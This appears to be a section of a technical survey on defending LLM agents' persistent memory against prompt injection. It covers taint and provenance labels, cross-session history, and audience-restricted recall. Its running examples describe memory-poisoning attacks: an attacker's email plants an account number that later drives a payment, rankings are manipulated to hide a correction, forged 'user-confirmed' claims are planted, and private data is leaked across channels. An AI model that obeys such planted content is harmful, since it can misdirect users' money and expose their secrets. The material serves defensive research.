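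The same argument applies to secrecy. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a laboratory agent that learns one researcher's preferred methods and writes them into a shared guide. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent answers from the guide and reveals unpublished work. If reading the guide had counted as reading the first researcher's sessions, a secrecy rule could have prevented the leak.

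### Four answers

The simplest alternative is to trust memory and count nothing in it as an untrusted read. The memory belongs to the agent and its user, and in most of the attacks described so far an outsider cannot write to it directly. This approach also blocks no work. But it relies on everything in memory being trustworthy. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested a baseline that checks labels within a session but accepts stored memory as clean. Attackers achieved their goal in 84 percent of direct attacks and 68 percent of laundered ones, the same rates as with no defence.

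Louck presents this baseline as representative of CaMeL and FIDES. Jiang and colleagues caution that a result from the configuration he tested does not show that every deployment of those systems would fail. Their caution is fair, since FIDES would behave differently if its builder kept the labels between sessions.

A stricter answer counts every read of a derived entry. *Trojan Hippo* includes a working version for its email assistant. Write L for the session's current label and ℓ(e) for the label of entry e. Two rules are enough:

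- when the agent reads e, L becomes L ⊔ ℓ(e);
- when the agent writes a new entry e′, ℓ(e′) is set to L.

Opening the inbox also makes L untrusted. As in the formal model of FIDES, the taint then reaches Friday's session, and no model has to judge whether the email mattered. This is attractive because it leaves no judgment for an attacker to manipulate. But it also taints entries that the email didn't influence, simply because the agent wrote them afterwards.

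A third answer is that reading an entry counts as reading its source only if the source influenced the entry enough. The rule exists to limit influence, so supporters of this answer would rather measure influence than assume it. Ouyang and Hou record which entries the agent had retrieved when it wrote a new one, and give each link between entries a weight. An entry inherits distrust from an outside source if every link in the chain between them is strong enough, though the threshold has to be lower for longer chains.

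Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, ask whether the agent would still have taken the action if neutral text had replaced the source. They object that a rule that flags every path from a web page to a report also flags ordinary research. Their auditing tool, NeuroTaint, finds 93.5 percent of the flows in a benchmark they built, and 92.1 percent of the flows it reports are real. That would be useful for investigating incidents after the fact, which is the tool's purpose. Relying on it alone to allow payments would be risky, because attackers would look for flows it misses.

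The last answer is that reading a note counts as reading its source for some actions but not for others. An entry that came from an outsider can still inform a reply to the user, but it can't by itself authorise a payment, a change of settings or an outgoing message. Louck applies this to the value that matters most in the action, such as the payee of a payment. If the payee came from an untrusted entry, either two independent trusted sources must support it, for example the company's supplier register and the bank, or the user must authorise that exact payment.

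Xu and colleagues apply a similar idea to each claim within an entry. If several observations support a claim q, its authority is limited by the weakest of them:

authority(q) ≤ min { authority(o) : o supports q }.

A weekly summary can then contain one line with the user's authority and another with only the email's. Riskier actions require more authority. An agent can look something up based on outside content alone, but to make a purchase it needs a value that the user has confirmed.

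The source still matters on Friday whether we count by action or count every derived entry, but the two methods have different consequences. A sensible combination would keep the complete history of every entry and restrict only actions that could do serious harm. However, a check on the payee works only if harm reaches an action through a value, which isn't true in some of the following cases.

### Eight hard cases

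The table gives a verdict on each case, where "yes" means that reading the entry counts as reading the untrusted source.

| What the agent reads | Trust memory | Count every derived entry | Count by influence | Count by action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verbatim copy of the email | No | Yes | Yes | Yes for a payment or message, no for a reply to the user |
| A paraphrase of the email | No | Yes | Yes, if the measure recognises the reworded content | As for the copy, if the record of the source survived |
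| One account number in a summary of ten emails | No | Yes | Doubtful: it is a tiny part of the text | Yes for a payment to that account |
| The agent's own judgement that a supplier is reliable | No | Yes | Yes, if a different source would have changed the judgement | Doubtful: the judgement can decide the payment without supplying the account |
| "Searched, found nothing" | No | Yes, if an empty result counts as an untrusted read | Doubtful: there is no source text to remove | Doubtful: there is no value to trace |
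| A note the user dictated after the agent had read a web page | No | Yes, if the entry takes the session's label | No, unless the web page changed what the agent stored | No, if the record shows that the user supplied the value |
| A notes file the user later edited | No | Yes, at least for lines the user did not write | Yes for lines that still reflect the source | Yes for actions that use values from those lines |
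| A trusted entry whose retrieval an attacker manipulated | No | No: the entry itself is trusted | No, unless the measure covers retrieval | No: the value is trusted |

We can usefully test these verdicts by asking whether an outsider could have affected what the agent does next. The rule of trusting memory fails this test in nearly every row. The rule of counting every derived entry does best. It clearly misses only the manipulated retrieval, but it also counts some entries that no outsider affected.

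The account number shows why the amount of influence is hard to define. It might be a dozen characters in a page of text, so a measure based on how much of the summary came from the email would rate the email's influence as low, even though those characters determine where the payment goes. Cai and colleagues ask whether the action would change, which gives the right result here but requires knowing the action. An agent that assigns influence when it writes the entry on Wednesday can't know that Friday's task will be a payment.

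A note dictated by the user is the strongest case against counting everything the agent has read. Suppose the agent has just opened the inbox and the user says "remember that I prefer morning meetings". Under the two rules from *Trojan Hippo*, the preference is tainted even though it came from the user. The reason is that the model has already read the inbox when it writes the entry, so a planted instruction could alter what it saves. That reason no longer applies if the program copies the user's typed words into memory without involving the model.

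PerMIT draws roughly this distinction. The system trusts text that the user types but not text that the user pastes, and a note that the model writes can inform the agent but can't authorise a sensitive action. A gap remains if the user retypes something the agent has just reported from a web page. The typed copy counts as trusted, so the system relies on the user having meant it.

When a user edits a file, the system shouldn't treat the edit as approval of the whole file. A user who corrects a misspelt name on line three may not have checked the account number on line forty. If the system gives the whole file one label, it must either trust a line nobody checked or distrust a line the user wrote. Labelling each line separately avoids this problem, provided the agent doesn't later merge the lines.

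### When no text passes from the source to the action

The agent's judgement of a supplier, the empty search and the manipulated retrieval are all examples of an implicit flow. In an implicit flow, information affects a result by deciding what happens, without being copied into it. This short program contains one:

```
supplier = "Bolt"
if the web page praises Acme:
    supplier = "Acme"
```

Both names come from the user's list of approved suppliers, and no text from the web page is copied into `supplier`. But whoever writes the web page chooses which of the two suppliers gets the order. A tool that tracks only copied text would treat the value of `supplier` as trusted.

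If the web page does not praise Acme, the last line never runs and `supplier` keeps its original value, but that outcome also depends on the web page. A tracker that updates labels only when a line assigns a new value would miss this. A note saying that a search found nothing depends on its sources in the same way. If an attacker removes a warning from a website they control, the agent may record that it found no complaints about Acme. Because the attacker added no text, nothing in the note can be recognised as theirs.

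An analyst can read both branches of an ordinary program in its code. Cai and colleagues point out that a language model branches inside its weights, where nobody can inspect the branches this way. In one of their examples, an agent searches for material and would normally pass the result to a tool that runs code. A poisoned search result causes the agent to send the material to an outside address first, changing which tool it calls next. To detect this, they replace the search result with neutral text and check whether the agent still sends anything out.

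Cai and colleagues report that FIDES misses this example. That is surprising, because FIDES gives every response the label of the whole context, so a tool choice made after an untrusted search would also be untrusted. Cai and colleagues may be treating FIDES as a check on known paths between tools. Within a session, a label on the whole context does cover implicit flows through the model, because it applies regardless of which part of the context influenced the response.

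Jiang and colleagues go further and hide the search result from the model. In PerMIT, a search of untrusted memory returns a handle whether or not it finds anything, as does a failed read or a request for an entry that doesn't exist. The model's next step therefore cannot depend on whether the search was empty.

They state the resulting guarantee by comparing two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that may contain completely different untrusted memories. Write D(ρ) for the full record of what the system showed the user and what the user decided, and B(ρ) for everything the agent did. Then

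D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) implies B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂).

Untrusted memory can change the agent's behaviour only by changing the record of what the user saw and decided. This guarantee holds between runs with the same trusted starting state, typed input, random choices and schedule, and it does not cover timing. Jiang and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the proof for a single user. The guarantee is the strongest of these results on implicit flows, but it requires the agent to plan without knowing what is in its own untrusted notes until someone approves their release.

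An agent's effective history covers the events behind the entries it read, so it can omit an attacker's influence on which entries were retrieved. Suppose the user wrote a note with Acme's old bank account and later wrote a correction. The memory system returns the ten entries that best match the request. An attacker has planted enough entries about Acme payments to push the correction out of the top ten, and a filter then discards the planted entries because they are untrusted. The agent reads only the old note, which the user wrote. Its effective history therefore contains no untrusted event, even though the attacker kept the correction from being retrieved.

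One remedy is to include every entry that competed for a place in the results, but then one untrusted entry in a large store could taint every search. PerMIT instead searches trusted and untrusted entries separately, so an untrusted entry can't displace a trusted one. Ouyang and Hou exclude attacks on the retriever's ranking model from their threat model. Louck also cites Fei and colleagues, who argue in their work on memories stored as graphs that a class of provenance-based defences cannot protect the selection of entries.

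### How ordinary computing answered the question

Programmers faced a similar question long before language models existed, when they had to decide whether a program should trust data from its own database or disk. Several well-known security measures are based on the principle that storing data does not make it trustworthy.

Stored cross-site scripting is an attack on websites that display text written by their users. An attacker posts a comment containing program code, the site saves it, and the browsers of later visitors run the code with the site's privileges. Second-order SQL injection is a similar attack on a database. The attacker registers a user name containing punctuation with a special meaning in SQL, the language of database queries. The site stores the name safely. Later, another part of the site reads the name back, treats it as safe because it came from the site's own database,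 and inserts it into a new query. The punctuation changes what the query does, so it might reset an administrator's password.

The fix in both cases is to treat the stored data as untrusted whenever the site uses it. The site encodes the comment so that the browser displays the code instead of running it. For the database, it uses a parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the user name as part of the command. The site can then use the data without anyone having to approve it first.

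Bhattarai and Vu see prompt injection as another case of confusing commands with data. They argue that a system should use the channel text arrived through to determine its origin, since an attacker can imitate any wording. This supports keeping provenance tags outside a note's text. But the comparison with parameterised queries fails at the model, which receives commands and data in the same stream. No known encoding lets a model understand a sentence while guaranteeing that the sentence can't influence it. Such an encoding wouldn't help with the invoice anyway, because the attacker's account number contains no command.

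The programming language Perl has a taint mode that marks all input from outside the program and blocks its use in risky operations such as running system commands. File input counts as outside input even if the same program wrote the file. Perl therefore applies the strict answer without recording where the file's contents came from. To clear the taint, the programmer usually extracts the data with a pattern, for example one that accepts only digits. This works well when the danger comes from unexpected characters, but an attacker's account number has the same format as Acme's and would match the pattern. Perl also ignores some implicit flows. If a tainted value only decides which of two clean values the program picks, Perl treats the result as clean.

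RESIN, a research system that Alexander Yip and colleagues at MIT presented in 2009, is closer to what an agent's memory needs. A programmer attaches a policy to a piece of data. For example, the policy on a password might let a site email the password only to its owner. RESIN keeps the policy attached as the data moves through the program. When the program saves the data, RESIN saves the policy too, in a file's extended attributes or an extra database column, and restores it when the program reads the data back. An agent's memory could store provenance tags in much the same way.

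RESIN's method of tracking data between reading and saving doesn't carry over to agents. Ordinary programs copy and join strings, so RESIN can track which characters came from where. A language model generates new text, and its output has no character-by-character link to its input. The system has to either give the new entry the labels of everything the model read or estimate which inputs influenced it. RESIN also didn't track implicit flows, which matter more for an agent because its main job is to make choices based on what it reads.

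Windows attaches the Mark of the Web to files that a browser or email program downloads from the internet. It stores the mark beside the file's contents, and other programs check it later. Microsoft Office, for example, opens a marked document in a restricted view and blocks its macros, the small programs inside it. The user can remove the mark in the file's properties, which is a simple form of endorsement. Office's treatment of marked documents resembles counting by action, since the user can read the document but needs a further step to run its code.

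The mark disappears when someone copies the file to a USB stick whose file system can't store it, and some archive programs have failed to pass it on to the files they unpack. If a user types the main points of a marked document into a new one, the new document has no mark. This is acceptable for Windows because the macros stay in the original. But when an agent summarises a web page in a new note, the planted instruction or account number can end up in the note.

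## How memory lengthens the history a rule covers

If reading a note counts as reading its source, the history window H has to include the events that led to the note, and the policy engine needs an exact record of which events those are.

### Effective history

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) models attacks that cross from one session to another. It gives two conditions for an earlier session to affect a later one. The earlier session must leave something that survives it, and the later session must bring some of that into the model's context. The paper lists databases, workspace files and the state of connected applications as things that can survive. A calendar event that the agent creates on Monday and reads on Friday therefore works as memory, even if nobody designed the calendar to be one.

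Effective history follows from these two conditions. The term is not an established one, and the definition below combines an idea from distributed computing with one from the theory of security rules. Write E(s, t) for the events of session s up to step t, and R(s, t) for the memory entries that the session has read by that step. For each entry m, let w(m) be the session and step in which the agent wrote it. Then

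Hist(s, t) = E(s, t) ∪ ⋃ Hist(w(m)), with m ranging over R(s, t).

A session's effective history consists of its own events so far and, for each memory entry it has read, the effective history of the session that wrote the entry, up to the moment of writing. This definition is recursive, but the chain always ends because a session can read only entries that have already been written.

A note carries only the history from before it was written. If the agent opens another email on Monday after saving the Acme note, that email can't have affected the note and doesn't count on Friday. An edit counts as a read of the old version followed by a write of the new one, so an entry revised in five sessions carries the history of all five. If the user types a line into the notes file, that line's history contains only the user's typing.

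Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined what "before" means for computers that exchange messages. One event happened before another if it came earlier in the same process, if it was the sending of a message and the other was the receipt of that message, or if a chain of such steps connects them. If we treat each session as a process, writing a memory entry as sending a message, and reading the entry as receiving it, the effective history contains the current event and everything that happened before it in Lamport's sense. Two sessions that run side by side and never read each other's notes are not in each other's history, whichever started first.

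Lamport's relation links an earlier event to any later one it could have affected, whether or not it did. Effective history also includes possible influence, so it matches the strict answer that counts every derived entry.

The other idea is the security automaton. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, uses a version of this model, which he traces to Schneider. A rule is a machine with a set of states. Each event moves the machine to a new state, and the machine blocks any event for which its current state has no move. The engine keeps no information about the past except the current state. The payment rule needs only two states, *clean* and *tainted*. Reading untrusted content moves the engine from *clean* to *tainted*, and the engine allows an unconfirmed payment only in the *clean* state.

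A security automaton processes a single sequence of events. An agent with memory has a branching history, since one session may load notes from five others. The engine that enforces its rules therefore also needs a way to combine the states from those sessions into one.

### The invoice as a trace

An engine can treat the session boundary in three ways. It can restart in the clean state. It can keep a single state for the whole store, so that after one tainted write, reading any entry taints the session. Or it can follow the two labelling rules of Piet and colleagues: save its state with each entry, and combine the saved state with the current one when the agent reads that entry.

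The table follows the Acme payment through Monday (M), Wednesday (W) and Friday (F), and gives the engine's state after each event.

| Event | Restart each session | One state for the store | One state per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1: user asks for the Acme invoice | clean | clean | clean |
| M2: agent reads the attacker's email | tainted | tainted | tainted |
| M3: agent writes the note | tainted | tainted, and so is the store | tainted, and so is the note |
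| W1: agent reads the note | clean | tainted | tainted |
| W2: agent writes the weekly summary | clean | tainted | tainted, and so is the summary |
| F1: user says "pay Acme" | clean | clean | clean |
| F2: agent reads the summary | clean | tainted | tainted |
| F3: agent requests the payment | **allowed** | **needs confirmation** | **needs confirmation** |

The definition of effective history gives the correct verdict:

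- Hist(F3) = {F1, F2, F3} ∪ Hist(W2)
- Hist(W2) = {W1, W2} ∪ Hist(M3)
- Hist(M3) = {M1, M2, M3}

The union includes M2, the untrusted read, so the payment needs a confirmation. Only the engine that restarts fails to require one, because it discards its record of the email at the end of Monday while the memory keeps the account number.

A second payment shows the opposite error. On Tuesday (T), in a session with no untrusted content, the user types in the account number of another supplier, Bolt, from a signed contract, and the program saves it. On Friday, the user asks the agent in a separate session to pay Bolt.

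| Event | Restart each session | One state for the store | One state per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: user types Bolt's account number | clean | clean | clean |
| T2: program saves it as an entry | clean | clean, but the store is still tainted | clean, and so is the entry |
| F4: agent reads that entry only | clean | tainted | clean |
| F5: agent requests the payment | **allowed** | **needs confirmation** | **allowed** |

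The Bolt payment should go through without confirmation because none of the information behind it came from a stranger. The engine that keeps one state for the whole store requires confirmation anyway, because of an email about a different company. The engine that saves a state with each entry handles both payments correctly, and for this rule it needs only one extra bit per entry.

The restart error long predates AI agents. Java and Microsoft's Common Language Runtime could decide what a piece of code was allowed to do by inspecting the stack, the list of functions still running. When an untrusted function returns, it leaves the stack, although the program may go on using its result. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, proposed basing the decision on all the code that had run. Fong later proved that stack inspection can't enforce even "no *b* once *a*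 has happened", because the stack is the same after *a* returns as it was before *a* ran. Similarly, an engine that restarts between sessions loses the record of the earlier session, although a note left by that session can still affect the next one.

Restarting does have the advantage of clearing old permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, describes two failures that come from keeping permissions too long. A permission the user gave for one purpose comes to cover another, or one user's access rights carry over to a different user. According to the survey, agents without memory avoid both failures only because their permissions reset between tasks. A restart drops restrictions as well as permissions, so an engine that carries its state forward has to separate the two. It should keep the mark showing that the agent read untrusted content, but let a permission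 lapse unless someone meant it to last. Only 72 of the 435 works the survey covered dealt with authority at all, so there is little research to guide that choice.

Restarting is also safe for the payment rule if tainted sessions can't write to memory. Piet and colleagues tested this defence with a program that skipped every memory write from the moment the agent opened the inbox until the session ended. Every entry in memory therefore had a clean history, so restarting lost nothing that the rule needed. The drawback is that the agent remembers nothing from its email sessions, including legitimate contact details. In the invoice example, Monday's note would not exist, so on Friday the agent would have to look for the invoice again, and the email would taint that session. This defence doesn't help with rules about quantities, because an engine that counts exported records would still start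 each session from zero.

### When every session loads a tainted entry

In the example above, the engine with a state for each entry did well because each Friday session read only one entry. Many agents load much more. In *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that carry over between sessions, the runtime puts a file called MEMORY.md into the system prompt at the start of every session. The agent can edit this file with its ordinary file-writing tool.

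When an agent loads its whole notes file each session, one line from Monday's email taints every later session. The builder wrote the rule to cover untrusted reads *since the session began*, but it now covers untrusted reads *since the store was created*, until someone deletes or endorses the tainted line.

The separate tags also become less useful over time. Every line the model writes after Monday ends up with the same tag, so the engine behaves as if it had one state for the whole store.

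By default, the same runtime wakes the agent every thirty minutes to carry out standing tasks listed in another file, HEARTBEAT.md, which the agent also writes. If each wake-up is a new session, that makes 48 tainted sessions a day, most with no user present to confirm anything.

An agent can shorten the history by reading less. Girrens and Wang do this in SPA by separating planning a task from executing it. The planning model sees a description of each stored result but not its contents. The program fetches the contents, with their original labels, only when it carries out the plan. On Friday, the model could plan the payment with no untrusted event in its history, while the account number would still be untrusted when it reached the payment tool. This works only if the email has not influenced the description. If a model wrote the description after reading the invoice, reading that description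 would bring the taint back into the planning model's history.

To test this, Girrens and Wang turned AgentDojo tasks into sequences of requests in which later requests need earlier results. With SPA's label checks on, attacks succeeded in 0.2 percent of cases, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 62.5 to 35.3 percent. On the original single-request tasks, the checks cut completion from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. The relative losses are almost the same, at 44 and 45 percent, so carrying labels from one request to the next seems to add little to the loss. Most of it comes from refusing to let outside data drive important actions, which the checks also do within a single request.

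### Which rules a tag can carry

Saving the engine's state with each entry works for the payment rule because two states are easy to combine. Other rules need more. Write f(H) for the state that a rule needs when the history is H. Tags give exact verdicts if there is some operation ⊕ for which

f(H₁ ∪ H₂) = f(H₁) ⊕ f(H₂)

holds for every pair of histories. When the agent reads an entry, the engine can then work out the new state from the two old ones, without going back to the events.

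Rules about whether something has *ever happened* pass this test. The state is yes or no, and the combined state is yes if either part is yes. Two notes from the same session have overlapping histories, but counting the same event twice doesn't change the combined state.

Fong studies the wider class of rules that depend only on which past events occurred, regardless of their order or number. This class includes the low-water-mark rule and a rule that sorts programs by what they do. Under the sorting rule, a program that opens a network connection counts as a browser and may not open the user's files afterwards. For all these rules, an entry can carry the set of relevant events, and the engine combines sets by taking their union.

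When notes in memory are tagged with counts, a later session can't always combine the tags correctly. Suppose an agent may export at most 100 customer records. It exports 60 in one session and then writes two notes, each tagged "60". If a later session reads both notes and adds the tags, it gets 120, which would block the agent even though it may still export 40 records. Taking the larger tag gives the correct total, 60. But if the notes come from two different sessions that exported 60 records each, the correct total is 120, and taking the larger tag would let the agent export another 40. The tags are the same in both cases but the correct totals differ, so no calculation from the two tags alone can always be right.

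A longer tag solves the problem by keeping a separate tally for every session in an entry's history, such as {Monday: 60} or {Monday: 60, Tuesday: 60}. To combine two tags, the engine keeps the larger tally for each session and then adds those tallies. The total is exact because a session's count only rises and a later note's tally includes everything in an earlier one. Distributed databases count events in a similar way.

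For exports, though, effective history is probably the wrong window. The limit protects customers, who lose the same amount of data whether or not the current session has read a note about earlier exports. An agent that loaded no notes would start with an empty history and a full allowance. A single ledger for all sessions is simpler and safer, both for exports and for a limit of one payment per day. Effective history suits rules about what may have influenced the agent or what went into a particular output, such as a limit on how many customers' records one report may draw on.

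To enforce a rule about the order of events, an engine needs the sequence in which they happened. Suppose the agent may send a contract only if a lawyer approved it after the last edit. The set {edited, approved} is the same whichever came first, so the engine can't decide from the set. Fong proves in general that an engine that keeps only a set can't enforce some rules of this kind. He also notes that the engine could store each event with its position in the sequence. The set would then include the order, but the tag would be a copy of the history.

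With several sessions, even that may not show which event came first. If the agent edited the contract in one session and received the approval in another, and neither session read the other's notes, neither event happened before the other in Lamport's sense. The engine then needs reliable times for both events and should refuse if it doesn't have them.

| Rule depends on | Example | What each entry carries | How the engine combines tags |
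|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current action | Never delete backups | Nothing | Not needed |
| Whether something ever happened | No unconfirmed payment after an untrusted read | One bit | Yes if either is yes |
| Which things have happened | No work for a client's competitor | A set of names | Union |
| How often something happened | At most 100 records behind one report | A tally for each session | Larger tally for each session, then add |
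| The order of events | Approval must follow the last edit | Events with session, step and time | Union, then sort |

### Rules that forbid a combination

The example about a client's competitor comes from a consulting rule known as the Chinese Wall. A consultant who has seen one company's confidential files may not open those of its rivals. Sets of names combine exactly, but the combined set can be one that no single session could have reached. Suppose one session reads Acme's files, another reads those of its rival, Bolt, and each writes a note. An engine that treats sessions separately allows both reads. A third session that loads the two notes exposes the model to both companies' secrets without opening a file. To prevent this, the engine has to treat loading a note as an event it can refuse. Checking only later tool calls would be too late, because both notes would already be in the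 model's context.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) forbids a combination of three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until there is a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties "within a session". If a task needs all three and the agent doesn't start a new session, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The text describes a new session only in passing, as one with "a fresh context window", and doesn't mention memory. This definition is adequate for an agent without memory, but an agent with memory can load old content into its fresh window. The three properties can then combine across sessions even though each session stays within the limit.

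| First session, which writes a note | Second session, which loads the note | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A: reads a web page | B and C: opens the mailbox and sends messages | A planted instruction in the note makes the agent forward private mail |
| A and B: reads a stranger's email and the payroll file | C: posts a project update | A planted instruction puts salaries in the note, and the update repeats them |
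| B: reads the payroll file | A and C: browses the web and fills in forms | A planted instruction on a web page makes the agent submit what the note contains |

Saving a note could itself count as a change of state, and so as C. Bhattarai and Vu, who warn about nearly the same three conditions, list writing to persistent memory among an agent's external actions. On that reading, the first session in the second row has all three properties and needs supervision, but the first sessions in the other two rows still have only two.

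Adding up the properties over the whole effective history would catch every row, but also harmless cases. Suppose an agent files an expense claim using the user's bank statement (B and C) and saves a note about it. A later session loads the note and reads a web page (A), but cannot send or change anything. The history contains all three properties, yet the web page can't cause harm because the agent filed the claim before reading it.

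Meta describes the danger as a chain from A through B to C, so it allows an agent to browse the web and then open internal systems in the same session, provided that the agent gives up outside communication when it opens them. The same reasoning works across sessions. A memory entry should be marked A if it derives from untrusted content and B if it derives from private data. C belongs to the current session, so the engine can check it when the agent tries to act. The two marks are essentially a trust label and a secrecy label, and an engine that already keeps both could enforce Meta's rule with no extra bookkeeping.

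Meta partly does this in its example of a coding agent with access to internal systems, where it suggests filtering everything in the context window by who wrote it. That filter would apply to a memory entry whose record names its original authors, but an entry whose record names only "the agent" would probably pass.

Under the extended rule, a personal assistant would need supervision before sending a message in almost any session that loaded notes from a mailbox, because most of those notes would have both marks. Meta concedes that human approval fits badly with background processes, and an agent that runs every thirty minutes is a background process.

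### Secrets in stored notes

A rule about secrets also depends on what happened in earlier sessions, but here the danger is where the information goes. On Tuesday, the agent reads the payroll file for the user and writes a note that Ben's pay rise has put the team over budget. On Thursday, in a new session, the user asks it to explain on the project's public page why a new hire has to wait. The agent loads the note and posts the reason. An engine that restarted on Thursday has no record that the agent read the payroll file, so it allows the post. If the note had kept the file's list of permitted readers, the engine would have blocked the post, because the public is not on that list.

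Cai and colleagues include a case like this in their benchmark. An agent that uses Mem0 stores a confidential financial forecast on day 1 and uses it while drafting an operations report on day 4. NeuroTaint saves its own tracking records at the end of the first session and reloads them at the start of the second, so it can connect the report to the forecast.

A history can also be too narrow when everything happens on the same day. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, describe an attack that requests private information in one channel and gets it disclosed in another. A consent check that follows a single conversation has no record connecting the two. They tested this and two other new attacks on a defence that prompts the model to track consent as a state machine. The defence had leaked between 1.9 and 3.0 percent of private items under earlier attacks,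 but it leaked between 43.8 and 75.6 percent under the new ones. It is in effect a security automaton written in English, and it fails because the model has to decide whether an event has occurred. When an attacker presents the request as joint work on a shared document, the model doesn't recognise it as a request for information, so the state machine stays in its first state.

FlowSeal, the defence that Shim and colleagues propose, labels each private record with its owner and runs a check outside the model on every write or share. The label is attached to the record, so it doesn't matter which conversation the request came from. Leaks fell to between 0 and 3.3 percent across their tests, and the agent completed 72.4 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best of the other defences. FlowSeal still relies on a model to judge whether a proposed text reveals a protected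 record, but it does so in a separate call that the attacker's conversation doesn't reach. The tests leave out prompt injection, so they don't cover an attacker who plants instructions in memory.

Reading a secret note in the user's own session does no harm unless the information reaches someone who shouldn't have it. The program can often determine who is present before it loads anything, so it can leave the note out when someone there shouldn't see it. Leaving it out also avoids restricting the rest of the session.

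### Memory that depends on who is present

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, builds a memory on this principle for an assistant that talks to several people on its owner's behalf. Each item carries an audience, the people who were present when the program recorded it. The program takes their identities from the email or chat service and never from the model. Write V for the people present now, and A for an item's audience. The item may enter the model's context only if

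V ⊆ A,

meaning that everyone present belongs to the audience. A fact from a group chat with Alice and Bob can come up again when the assistant talks to Bob alone. A fact that Alice shared privately can't. If the program is unsure who is present, it loads only public items.

Recording a new item can't accidentally give anyone access to an old fact. Everything in the context has already passed the test, so its audience includes all of V, and anything the assistant records in that conversation has V as its audience. The owner can deliberately widen access, but only to a specific item and for a specific group, and later summaries don't inherit the wider access.

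Liu generated 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people and tested two versions of the design, a flat store and a graph of relationships. The two versions assembled 200,000 contexts, none of which contained a forbidden item. An ordinary relevance search, which did not check who was present, put forbidden items in 82 percent of its contexts. The rule excludes forbidden items by design, so their absence shows only that two separate implementations followed the rule.

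The results for recall are more informative, because a strict filter might have made the assistant miss information it needed. Recall@5 measures how much of the information needed for an answer, counting only what the people present are allowed to know, appears among the five items retrieved.

| Memory design | Recall@5 | Contexts with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|
| Audience check before ranking (both versions) | 0.972 | 0% |
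| Ordinary search, then remove forbidden items | 0.972 | 0% |
| Separate memory for each session | 0.740 | 0% |
| Ordinary search with no check | 0.674 | 82% |

The audience check improved recall because facts about other people no longer took up places in the results. When eight such facts competed on one type of question, recall fell from 0.974 to 0.616 with the ordinary search but stayed at 0.974 with both of Liu's versions. A separate memory for each session is like an engine that restarts. It prevents leaks, but when Bob asks privately about something he heard in the group chat, the agent can't retrieve it.

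Removing forbidden items after the search worked just as well as checking before it. That result depends on the size of the test, in which the search returned twenty candidates and there were at most eight facts about other people. With more such facts, forbidden items could fill all twenty places, and removing them would leave no results.

The 82 percent counts contexts in which the model could have revealed something, and is a poor guide to how often it would. Liu also looked for answers that attributed one person's fact to another, and found 7 in about 10,000 with the ordinary search and none with the new design, too few to confirm a difference under the planned test. All the histories came from one generator, and one model answered the questions. The guarantee also depends on identifying people correctly. If the program mistakes Bob's address for Alice's, it will show Bob everything that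 Alice may see.

Combining sources can leave a summary with too small an audience to be useful, much as one tainted line can restrict a whole store. A weekly summary of ten private conversations with ten different people has only the owner in its audience, so the assistant could never use it with anyone else. Liu's design splits a summary into one item per audience where it can. If a summary can't be split, its audience is limited to the people included in every source's audience. In a small test, this kept all eight derived items available to people entitled to them, whereas suppressing all derived items kept none available.

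## Recording where a memory entry came from

A policy engine can work out an entry's effective history only if some program recorded that history when the agent wrote the entry. The engine can't recover it later from the text, since an account number looks the same whether it came from a stranger's email or a signed contract. The provenance tag therefore has to include all the information a later rule might need.

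### What a tag contains

Six items are enough for the rules discussed so far. For the Acme note that the agent saved on Monday, they would be:

| Item | Value for Monday's note | What a rule can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The agent, acting for the user | Deciding who may change the entry |
| Channel | Incoming email | Deciding whether an outsider could have written the content |
| Source | The email's message ID and a hash of its text | Finding every entry that came from this email |
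| Parents | The read of the email (M2), no earlier entries | Working out the effective history |
| Session label at the time of writing | Untrusted, readable by the user only | Deciding whether Friday's payment needs a confirmation |
| Time | Monday, 09:40, third event of the session | Deciding which event came first |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Changing even one character of the text gives a different hash.

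An entry's writer is easy to confuse with its channel, the route by which the content reached the system. The agent writes almost everything in its own memory, so a tag that names only the writer is the same for the Acme note as for a harmless reminder. Recording the channel distinguishes them.

The session label is enough for the payment rule, but the other items matter for rules written later. Suppose the user's company decides in June that no payment may go to an account supplied by a first-time sender. The engine can use the message ID to look up who sent the invoice and apply the new rule to the old note. If the note were marked only "untrusted", the engine would have to treat every email alike. If the program gave a source the wrong label, it can use the recorded parents to find everything derived from that source and recompute the labels.

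### Why the label comes from the channel

The attacker could write in the invoice that the user has already confirmed the account number. If a model writes both the note and its tag, it might tag the number as confirmed because of this claim. If ordinary code sets the tag based on the channel instead, the claim gets the same tag as the rest of the email and doesn't affect how the number is tagged.

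Xu and colleagues' Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) works this way. The model can write anything in the text of a memory, but the policy engine reads only the fields that the platform fills in, so it recognizes a confirmation only if the user interface recorded it.

The alternatives did badly in their tests. One was a filter that blocked risky text unless it contained a phrase such as "user-confirmed". On memories made from 3,680 web pages, about half of them malicious, the filter let 35.6 percent of attacks through and blocked 34.5 percent of legitimate actions. They also had a model infer each memory's origin from its wording, using 726 cases based on AgentDojo runs. A strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a lenient one let 98.4 percent of attacks succeed.

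Louck tested defences against an attacker who knew how they worked and planted false claims that the finance department or the bank had verified a value. When the defence used a model to judge the content, 12.9 percent of these attacks succeeded. None succeeded against his own system, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), which ignores such claims and relies on the origin recorded for each entry.

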